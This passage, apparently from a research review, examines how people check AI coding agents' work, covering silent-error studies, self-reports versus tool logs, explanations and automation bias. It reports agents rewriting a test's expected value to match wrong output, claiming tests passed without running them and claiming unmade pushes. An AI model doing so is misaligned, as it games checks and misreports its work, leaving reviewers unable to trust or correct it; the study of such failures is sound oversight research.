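| Not fixed: targeted check of the wrong risk | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Not fixed: revealing evidence misread | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Not fixed: error recognized, repair failed | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fixed after a targeted check | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed in another way | 1 | 1 | 2 |
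| All silent errors | 36 | 35 | 71 |

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 reviews, so few simply trusted the pass. In 40 reviews they made a check relevant to the task's requirements. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the error, in 30 they recognized it, and in 26 they repaired it. They fixed two more errors without a targeted check, at least one of them by reading and editing the code.

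More reviews failed at the start than at any later stage. Only 56% reached a targeted check, but after that about seven in eight got through each stage (35 of 40, then 30 of 35, then 26 of 30). Of the 43 errors that stayed in the code, 29 (two-thirds) were in reviews that never reached a targeted check. Another five survived because the participant examined the wrong risk, five because they misread the evidence, and four because the repair failed.

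Participants' accounts are consistent with these counts. One assumed the solution was correct once the test cases and pre-merge checks had passed. Another was working on a function that was supposed to merge tags regardless of capitalization. This participant noticed that the supplied example had no tags that differed only in capitalization and wrote a test for them, which the code failed.

The figure of 29 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers could classify only what participants visibly did. Someone who read the code with refunds in mind, saw nothing wrong and moved on would count as having made no targeted check. The classification also took judgement, and a second researcher who classified about a quarter of the material agreed with the first 75% of the time.

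The proportions also depend on which six errors the researchers planted. The share that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so a different set of errors could have made the overall 39% much higher or lower. The functions were short, and one participant admitted making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. In a large codebase, reviewers would have more at stake, but they would also have to find the right question to ask in far more code.

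### Asking the agent to check its own work

Asking an agent whether its code is right takes little effort, but the agent has usually checked already. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten command-line agents tried to verify their work in 99.5% of cases once they had a complete solution, yet many wrong solutions survived. The agents mostly failed by missing errors, since the errors they did report were usually real.

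Passing the agent's own tests is also weak evidence that code is correct. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents extend a program in stages. When the agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the code passed the benchmark's tests 52.7% of the time, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. Stages where the agent's tests covered every stated criterion did somewhat better, but 45% of them still failed.

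An agent that has misunderstood a requirement can build the same misunderstanding into its tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in failed engineering simulations, the agents' verification most often fell short because the tests covered too little and the consistency checks were too generic. In one case, the model Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its own wrong output, so the revised tests passed even though the program was still wrong.

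Tests written by agents can help if the reviewer understands what they cover, notices what they leave out and can interpret the results. Dissanayake and colleagues do not conclude that people should avoid them. The hard part is thinking of the case to test, and a reviewer who asks for a test with a $40 charge and a $40 refund has already done that.

### Seeing the evidence and missing the error

More evidence might not have helped in the five reviews where participants misread the evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch studied this kind of failure in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). Their participants were engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check each diagnosis against the system's readings. In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong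 diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it.

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked participants what they had seen. Five participants had accepted a wrong diagnosis after opening all the relevant readings, so a log of their clicks would have shown a complete check. Yet four of the five could not report the readings correctly, and three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been well below normal. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

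Radiologists make similar errors. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes work by Kundel and Nodine on how radiologists miss nodules in chest X-rays. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In the other 70%, they looked at it but did not recognize it or misjudged it.

The students and the radiologists knew what to look for. The students had learned in training which readings go with which fault, and the radiologists were searching for nodules. Reviewers of the agent's code had to work out what might be wrong, which may be why more of their failures came at the beginning. The comparison is loose because each study defines its stages differently.

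### Confidence, time and skill

Participants were almost as confident when they had missed an error as when they had fixed it. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. For 34 of the 43 errors they left in the code (79%), the rating was 4 or 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when they had failed to fix the error and 4.30 when they had fixed it.

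Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were more informative. These ratings averaged 4.14 for errors they fixed and 3.49 for errors they didn't. The 16 people who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were not useful for comparing people, because those who generally gave high ratings did not check more than those who gave low ones.

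Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the difference must be the time it took to make and test the repair, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have revealed the other errors. Time spent is also a poor indicator of whether reviewers are asking the right question. Participants spent longer on the class-times task (8.7 minutes on average), where only one succeeded, than on the billing task (6.1 minutes), where most did.

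People also spent more of their time not typing in the successful reviews (62%, against 43% in the unsuccessful ones), which fits with them stopping to read and think. Neither gaze data from smart glasses nor heart and breathing data from a watch reliably showed whether someone was about to miss an error.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with fixing more of them. This makes sense if the main difficulty is thinking of what could go wrong in the code, since delegating tasks to an agent gives little practice in that.

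Skilled reviewers can still be misled, however. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

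### After feedback and after a visible failure

Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35). They did extra checking in 92% of reviews in the first round and 91% in the second, but their checks were better in the second. Nine fewer reviews failed in that round: five fewer ended without a targeted check, three fewer failed because people misread the evidence, and one fewer failed because someone examined the wrong risk.

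The feedback may not explain all of the improvement. Every participant received it, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice with the interface and the agent. The feedback may also have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling good code from bad. After failing a task they thought had gone well, one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". A false alarm rate for the tasks with correct code would help distinguish suspicion from better judgment, but the paper doesn't report one. Confidence hardly changed, averaging 4.17 on silent-error tasks in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

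An obvious error might also be expected to put people on their guard, and in interviews before the experiment some regular AI users said as much. One recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Overall, though, participants fixed about as many silent errors after a visible failure as before one. The exception was the very next task. When the silent error came immediately after the visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. (The paper's overall rate after a visible failure, 40%, implies 14 fixes instead of 13, so one of these counts is probably off by one.)

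A single correct result may therefore be enough to make people relax again. But the second figure comes from only six participants, and the researchers treat it as suggestive, even though the difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty.

Manzey and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect. In their second experiment, the aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 accepted another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail. Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses in between, those who had seen the early failure still checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others.

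The difference may depend on what people learn from seeing a failure. The students saw the aid make the same kind of mistake that they would later have to catch, and they knew which readings would reveal it. In the programming study, an empty list gave participants no hint about refunds or back-to-back classes. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, supports this explanation. Its 24 participants monitored the aid's alarms more carefully after it had missed some faults, but were no more careful about its diagnoses. Seeing failures is not a dependable remedy elsewhere either, since *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* lists it among measures that have had little success.

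### Helping reviewers find the right question

Links and highlights, like those in the redesigned Magentic-UI interface, help reviewers who already have a question in mind. If a reviewer never wonders about refunds, a faster route to the refund code makes little difference. Many reviews in the programming study failed at this stage, before the reviewer had thought of the relevant question.

By a rough calculation, if a better display had prevented all five misreadings and all four failed repairs, participants would have fixed 37 errors instead of 28. Getting participants to make a targeted check in only half of the 29 reviews that lacked one would have achieved about the same, if they had done as well as the others, who fixed 26 of 40.

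Even beginners can often fix a small error once a failing test shows them it exists. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted small bugs in otherwise correct AI-written code and gave it to 917 students in an introductory programming course, who could see which tests failed. The students edited the code directly more often, and succeeded at the next attempt more often, than when the AI's code failed because of a problem with their own prompt.

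Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces could help reviewers catch errors that no test reveals by showing what passing tests establish, flagging untested requirements, and helping reviewers write and interpret a test. In the billing task, a note that no test included a refund would have been more useful than a tidier view of the code. The researchers did not build or test such an interface. It would also need a complete list of requirements, and that list could omit a case like back-to-back classes, as the tests did.

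The timing of such help may matter too. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use the coding agent Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four paid attention at the start, while they worked out what the task required and Cline proposed a plan. While Cline wrote and ran the code, two of them looked away from the screen, and another said, "I'm not reading all of that." At the end, they mostly judged the work by whether the Excel file looked right. Only one went back to give Cline clearer instructions, after noticing inconsistencies in the output.

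Afterwards, none of the four engineers could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could summarize the first one. Catalan and colleagues planted no errors, so these answers don't show that the engineers missed anything. A person can also check a script well without counting its functions. But if users usually pay the most attention during planning, that could be a good time to ask them which cases the result must handle, before they have a plausible result to accept.

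## What agents show their reviewers, and how it affects judgement

A reviewer who skips the trace has only the result and the agent's self-report to judge by. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' self-reports with logs of their tool calls, which the software around the agent records automatically. The study used 5,851 sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. On average, a self-report mentioned about one in eleven logged actions.

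### How much of a run the self-report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call their measure omission. It is the share of logged actions that no claim in the self-report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim matches ÷ all actions in the log)

A language model first split each report into separate claims. If a claim named a file or command, simple rules then tried to match it to the log. A model handled the claims the rules couldn't match, about half of the total. Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, reports left out an average of 90.6% of actions.

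That figure depends heavily on the matching rule, which lets each claim match only one action. If an agent writes that it corrected the date in all twelve invoice templates, the claim covers one edit and the other eleven count as omitted. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so a typical report could cover at most about 7% of the log, even if it was honest and well written. The finding therefore largely reflects how short the reports are. The measure also counts all actions alike, although reviewers don't need to hear about every file the agent opened. It would be more useful to know how often reports leave out something a reviewer would have wanted to know.

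The second measure, recoverability, is meant to show how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. Instead of human readers, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, listed the types of action each report implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich scored the list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were in the log with the share of the log that the list covered. The average was 0.20, which is why they say a reader could recover about a fifth of the log.

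Short lists also score low even when they are accurate. A list of four correct actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59 actions, close to the median score of 0.14. The model was also told not to add steps that a competent agent would probably have taken. A developer would infer such steps, for example that an agent that edited a file almost certainly opened it first, and so might recover more actions than the model did.

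Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand two steps that relied on a language model. The model's extraction of the agents' plans met the standard the researchers had set in advance, but its judgements of whether the logs supported the agents' claims failed the check. In a sample of 99 claims, the model found support for 67%, while a person reading the same logs found support for 36%. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate of how many claims were unsupported. They argue that the omission figure still holds, because a model that credits the agent too readily would make reports look more complete than they are.

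The omission rate in agents' reports was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is weak evidence that the work is bad.

### Omissions, false claims and unstated assumptions

An omission can mislead a reviewer even if every sentence in the report is true. Suppose the agent that fixed the web shop's invoice dates also deleted a test that kept failing, but its self-report describes only the fix. A reviewer can still find the deletion in the log or among the changed lines.

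To catch false claims, reviewers need a different check: looking for the action that would make the claim true. In one of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined by hand, the agent wrote "All tests pass", although it had only searched through the test files and never run them. In another, the agent claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no command that would have done so. About a third of all claims were about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", and these are often harder to check. A log can establish that a test ran, but the test may not be good enough to confirm that the bug is fixed.

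A reviewer may find no sign of an unstated assumption in the log. The agent left a box unticked and so priced the aquarium passes as if the family lived outside Washington State. No logged action contradicts the report, and the report contains no false statement about residency because it doesn't mention it.

### When the evidence comes from the agent that made the error

Asking an agent to explain more may not help reviewers catch its errors, because the explanation comes from the same source as the work. If an agent reads a museum's student price as the adult price, its summary will give the wrong adult price, and its explanation will subtract that figure correctly. The interface may also add a green tick for "adult price found" on the agent's word, as the hand-made checklists in the Magentic-UI experiments did. The reviewer would then seem to have three pieces of evidence that agree, but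 all three derive from the same misreading.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for a related problem, in which agents report what they planned to do instead of what they did. They measured how closely the sequence of action types in each report matched the sequences in the plan and the log, then subtracted the log match from the plan match to get an index. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan. For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but do only the first two and report all three. The whole report matches the plan and two-thirds of it matches the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

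The median index was zero, so reports did not generally follow the plan more closely than the work. The index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55, but some of that rise follows from the definitions. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the index cannot be positive. This weakens the correlation as evidence that agents describe abandoned plans as completed work.

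Some evidence comes from sources other than the agent, such as the log, the output of a test runner or the aquarium's price page. But the agent chooses which tests to run and which pages to open, so a reviewer may confirm that a price is on the page without noticing that the page belongs to an unofficial site.

### Judging assertions with and without an explanation

An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers have proposed that developers review AI-written assertions instead of the longer code they describe. This works only if developers can tell good assertions from bad ones. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and colleagues (2026) tested whether 86 Python programmers could do so. Participants saw a short function, a written description of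 what it should do, and an assertion from a language model. They judged whether the assertion fitted the function and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

Participants caught only 49% of the incorrect assertions (the detection rate) and judged 26% of the correct ones to be incorrect (the false alarm rate). Pooled across participants, these rates give a d' of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3, so participants had some ability to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones and leaned towards accepting them. Their confidence averaged about 4 whether they were right or wrong. They spent an average of 123 seconds on incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted.

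One function returned the items that two lists have in common, each listed once. The incorrect assertion compared this result with a list that kept duplicates. For example, if the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion compares it with two 1s and raises an error. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion judged it incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

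Most of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. Kaufman and colleagues varied the comments so that some matched the assertion exactly, while others were too strict, too loose or simply wrong. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, although the researchers had predicted they would. Even exact comments did not help significantly, and participants took about 20 seconds longer with them than with no comment.

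Comments that were too loose, leaving out something the assertion required, had the worst results. Accuracy was 54% with these comments and 63% with no comment, yet average confidence was higher with them (4.25 against 3.99). The rise in confidence is the firmer finding. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with exact comments, and then narrowly, in an analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons. Wrong comments did not significantly lower accuracy. The evidence that poor explanations make people less accurate is therefore tentative and limited to one type of poor explanation.

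An exact comment doesn't help because it only restates the assertion. If the assertion is wrong, the comment repeats the error, and the programmer still has to compare it with what the function is supposed to do. In a follow-up, ten developers thought aloud while judging five functions. They got the best results, for both versions of the assertion, on a function where they could compare the assertion with the requirements part by part. One developer saw straight away that the assertion lacked the requirement that all the numbers be integers. Developers who relied on intuition were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

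Kaufman and colleagues used short functions and assertions from older models, so the exact percentages may not apply to a current agent's work. They found no evidence that experience with programming or AI tools made participants more accurate.

### What earlier experiments found about explanations

Researchers had been testing explanations of AI advice for years before agents became common. Many early results looked encouraging, but in the studies reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people with an AI system and its explanations did better than people alone and worse than the AI system alone. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51%, the AI system 87%, and the two together 75%. When the AI system is more accurate than the people using it, explanations can raise accuracy just by making people agree with the system more often.

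Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which people and the AI system were about equally accurate. Participants recruited online either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the system's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

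Participants were not significantly more accurate when the system explained its answers than when it showed only its confidence. On the beer reviews, for example, they scored 89% with confidence only and 88% when the system also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explaining the system's answer tended to make people more accurate when the answer was right, but when it was wrong, they became less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions. This didn't happen on the book reviews, where most of the system's errors were easy to see. Explanations written by a person did no better overall, so poor machine-written explanations can't be the whole problem.

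*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with sources. Eighty people each judged 20 difficult factual claims, half of them false. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw an explanation by ChatGPT of why the claim was true or false. Overall accuracy was 59% with the claim alone, 73% with passages and 74% with the explanation. Reading the explanation took 1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53 for the passages.

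The groups had similar averages but responded very differently to errors. The next table splits the claims by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the right answer. It also includes a group that saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides and one that saw passages and the explanation.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
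| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, participants who saw only its explanation followed it 65% of the time and did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the ones ChatGPT got right. When they rejected a wrong explanation, it was most often because it contradicted itself. Showing participants arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance but also made them less accurate when ChatGPT was right.

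The tie between passages and explanations depends on how often ChatGPT was right, which was on 78% of the claims. If the rates in the table stayed fixed, the two groups of readers would be equally accurate when ChatGPT was right about 70% of the time. With a system that was right 95% of the time, people reading explanations would score about 84% and people reading passages 78%, but those reading explanations would still accept roughly two-thirds of the system's errors.

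*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence made a significant difference. Some kinds of explanation may still help, because this finding averages over many kinds and the results varied widely between experiments.

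A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI system at a task, the two together tended to do better than either alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the system 73% and the two together 90%. When the system was better, people tended to make its results worse. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the system. If that is right, reviewers will find it hardest to correct an agent on tasks where it usually outperforms them.

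*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up in which AI agents searched for papers and extracted the results, is more favourable to explanations. Across 420 papers about generative AI, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This compares different experiments, which may differ in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as exploratory. Because the baseline is people without AI, an explanation that persuades people to follow an accurate system would also count as a success. On average, people working with AI still did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

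### Sources and expressions of doubt

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) studied both explanations and sources in language models' answers. Explanations again made people rely more on the answers, including wrong ones. Clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation could also reduce overreliance when people noticed them, which fits Si and colleagues' findings on self-contradiction. But when an agent applies a wrong price consistently, the reviewer has no inconsistency to notice.

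Agents can also express uncertainty with phrases such as "I'm not sure…". Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, studied such phrases in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that the phrases prompt users to verify an answer, and they report positive effects on user experience. People who verified answers using the agent's own explanation reported less trust and reliance than those who checked the information sources, but found the process more seamless.

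These outcomes don't show whether anyone caught more errors. Lower trust is an improvement only if people lose trust mainly in wrong answers, and higher trust after reading a source may be justified. The agent's doubts also can't reveal every error. If it misreads a price without any sign of difficulty, it may express no doubt, and a reviewer who checks only the doubtful parts will then skip that price.

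### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. For a single decision, it argues, this matters more than whether the explanation accurately describes how the system reached its answer.

In their main example, an AI system claims that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the system. If the system draws the path, the person can trace it and reject it if it crosses a wall. The system didn't draw the maze, so it can't move the walls to make a wrong path look right. Tracing the path also takes much less time than finding it. An explanation is useful to a reviewer only if they can check it against something independent of the agent, and if checking it takes less work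 than redoing the task.

The format of an explanation doesn't determine whether it has these properties. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted encyclopedia, a person can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. But if it judges a film review to be positive and highlights a positive sentence, a person would still have to read the rest, because the review may go on to call the film terrible.

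To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and check whether people and AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five results where explanations allowed verification. It also did better in three of the other 24, but in those studies it did so without explanations as well. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known. At least one of the five is also open to dispute, because Bansal and colleagues had earlier counted the same trivia study among those where the combination did not beat the AI system.

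Partial verification can still be useful. Fok and Weld expect that drawing 90% of the path through the maze would help, because the person would only have to solve the last stretch. Verification can also confirm an answer without being able to rule it out. If the drawn path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another may exist, so the person still has to solve the maze. The links in the list of tuna recipes have the same limitation.

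A small change to the question can make an explanation much less useful. Suppose the maze has three exits and the system labels one as the nearest. Drawing the path to that exit doesn't help much, because the person also needs the shortest paths to the other two to check the answer. The same applies when an agent recommends a flight as the cheapest and links only to that flight.

Fok and Weld also acknowledge that an explanation can expose an error without verifying the answer. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust it. They think this rarely helps in practice, because a system can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer and can reach the right answer for a bad reason. A doctor who correctly distrusts the explanation still has to make the diagnosis unaided. For some questions, such as whether a prisoner will commit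 another crime after release, no explanation can verify the answer in advance.

The experiment by Si and colleagues shows why the effort of checking matters. Participants who saw ChatGPT's explanation together with the passages it cited had independent evidence to check it against. Yet where ChatGPT was wrong, they were less accurate than people who saw only the passages. They also took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people without the explanation. The explanation gave them an answer to rely on but didn't make the evidence quicker to check.

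A reviewer can easily and independently check an agent's claim that all tests pass by rerunning the tests. An assumption can be even easier to check once the agent has stated it. A parent who reads "I assumed you live outside Washington State" knows immediately whether that is true. But the agent may not state the assumption if it never treated leaving the box unticked as a choice.

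## How much people check, and where the saved time goes

When an interface makes evidence quicker to check, reviewers can do the same checks and finish sooner, or use the saved time to check more. They catch more errors only if they check more or if each check becomes better at exposing errors.

### A simple model of checking

The following formula is an illustration with invented numbers. Nobody has fitted it to data.

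detection rate = (1 − u) × (1 − (1 − q)^k)

Here u is the share of errors that the display can't reveal, q is the chance that one check exposes an error that the display can reveal, and k is the number of checks. A review takes k times as long as one check.

If u is 0.25 and q is 0.3, the probability that two checks both miss a revealable error is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so together they catch 0.75 × 0.51, or 38% of all errors. Now suppose a new interface cuts the time per check from two minutes to one.

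| Interface and number of checks | Review time | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old interface, 2 checks | 4 minutes | 38% |
| New interface, 2 checks | 2 minutes | 38% |
| New interface, 4 checks | 4 minutes | 57% |
| New interface, 8 checks | 8 minutes | 71% |

A reviewer who still makes two checks finishes in half the time but catches no more errors. Spending the saved time on two more checks raises detection to 57%. More checks can't raise it above 75%, because the other 25% of errors aren't visible to the reviewer. The Magentic-UI comparison looks most like the second row, since review became slightly faster and detection stayed at 54%.

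Improving each check can catch as many errors as adding more checks. If q rises from 0.3 to 0.5, two checks catch 56% of errors. In the billing task, testing a refund instead of rerunning the supplied example would raise q. Listing the agent's assumptions would instead lower u, because it would show reviewers errors they could not see before. If u falls to 0.10 and q stays at 0.3, two checks catch 46%, and the most that any number of checks can catch rises to 90%.

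The model treats each check as an independent chance to find the error, so it overestimates how much repeated checks catch. Rerunning the same test adds nothing, and a reviewer who never thinks of refunds won't find a refund error even on the tenth check. Suppose each check has a 60% chance of exposing half of the revealable errors and no chance of exposing the other half. The average q is still 0.3, but two checks now catch only 32% of all errors and four catch 37%. The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes that reviewers recognize every error they expose and that all checks take the same time.

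### When reviewers stop

Another check is worth making if the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds the value of the reviewer's time. If 20% of outputs are wrong, the first check has a 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 4.5% chance of exposing an error. If a missed error would cost $100, that check is worth up to $4.50 of the reviewer's time. After two checks that find nothing, a third has only a 2.4% chance of exposing an error, so it is worth up to $2.40. More checks are therefore justified when a missed error would cost more or when each check takes less time.

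Few people would do this calculation. A reviewer might instead stop checking once they feel sure enough. In the model, a reviewer who knows that 20% of outputs are wrong starts out 80% sure that this one is right. Two checks that find no error raise that to 87% and four raise it to 90%, but no number of such checks can raise it above 94%. If only 2% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer starts out 98% sure, so someone satisfied with 95% would not check at all.

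Reviewers who stop checking once they feel sure enough can also become confident without good reason. A green tick that only repeats the agent's own claim doesn't help them find errors, but it may make them sure enough to stop.

### Cheaper checks and higher stakes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits in this way. Online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's path drawn on the maze, much as in Fok and Weld's example. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

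In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of three sizes. Among those who saw only the suggested exit, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in small ones. Drawing the path made no clear difference to overreliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or in medium mazes, where the researchers had predicted it would. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, drawing the path reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy.

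The path helped only when it was easy to follow. In a second experiment, the system gave its route in words ("left, up, right…"), and participants had to match each word to a step in the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the drawn path, and about as many as people who got no explanation.

A small exploratory experiment went further by turning the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But the software could color the path only because it already had the error's location. An agent that could mark its own mistakes this precisely would hardly need a reviewer to find them, though a separate checking program might be able to mark some.

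Larger bonuses also led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. In a fourth experiment, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and half of them also saw the drawn path. The path's estimated effect was more than twice that of the larger bonus, so making suggestions easier to check seems to have helped more than raising the bonus. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from separate statistical models, and even the larger bonus was small.

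These results show that people check more when checking is easy enough, but the mazes were unusually well suited to checking. Every wrong path contained a visible violation, so one careful look along a path was enough to judge it. In the model's terms, u was 0 and q was close to 1. An unstated assumption, such as the one about residency in the aquarium task, produces no visible violation.

### Less effort when the AI system is confident

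People also check less when an AI system reports high confidence in its answer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements were true or false. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true, and they could search the web before answering. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o rated it certain to be true than when it rated it 50% likely.

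In a second stage with new participants, each person judged some statements with the system's assessment and others knowing only what share of the whole collection was true. Seeing the assessment shortened the average review from 48 seconds to 45. People reported using outside sources for 63% of statements, down from 69%, but their accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%.

The lost effort did little damage. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often participants' own information, without the system's assessment, would have led them to the right answer. Seeing the assessment lowered that figure by only 0.1 percentage points overall, though by 2.7 points on statements the system rated very likely false. Checking less was mostly sensible here, because the researchers had calibrated the assessments against known answers and told participants so. A developer has no such guarantee when an agent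 confidently says it has fixed a bug.

Participants' main mistake was to trust themselves too much. When the system gave a statement a high or low probability of being true, they would have been right more often if they had followed its rating. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tried using the system's rating alone for those statements, leaving people only the ones it rated between 33% and 69% likely to be true. Accuracy rose to 74.9%, and the average time per statement fell from 45 seconds to 20, counting the automated ones as zero.

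This is a good use of reviewers' time if the goal is to get as many answers right as possible. But nobody checks the statements that the system gets wrong with high confidence. The system also decided alone when its confidence was only 70%, which would be reckless for a large payment.

### Reliable automation

Reviewers learn how reliable an agent is by working with it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied the effect of this experience in 1993. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and went up and down for others.

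When people had several tasks, those whose automation had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose automation varied in reliability. The researchers called this complacency. When watching the system was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. Someone who answers email while an agent runs resembles the participants with several tasks, while someone who sits down to review a finished run is closer to those with only one.

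Researchers disagree about whether "complacency" is a fair word for this. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, argued that missing a failure does not prove that a person was complacent. Anyone who divides their attention sensibly will rarely look at a reliable instrument, and so will sometimes miss a fault. To demonstrate complacency, researchers must show that people look less often than they should. The same applies to reviewing agents' work, because the stopping rule described earlier leads even a careful reviewer to check a reliable agent less.

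Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that experts become complacent as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it. It also concludes that training and instructions can't prevent people from following an automated aid's wrong advice. This last conclusion seems too strong, because in a later experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen an aid fail early on followed its wrong advice less often.

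### Rare errors

As errors become rarer, people may also miss a larger share of them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

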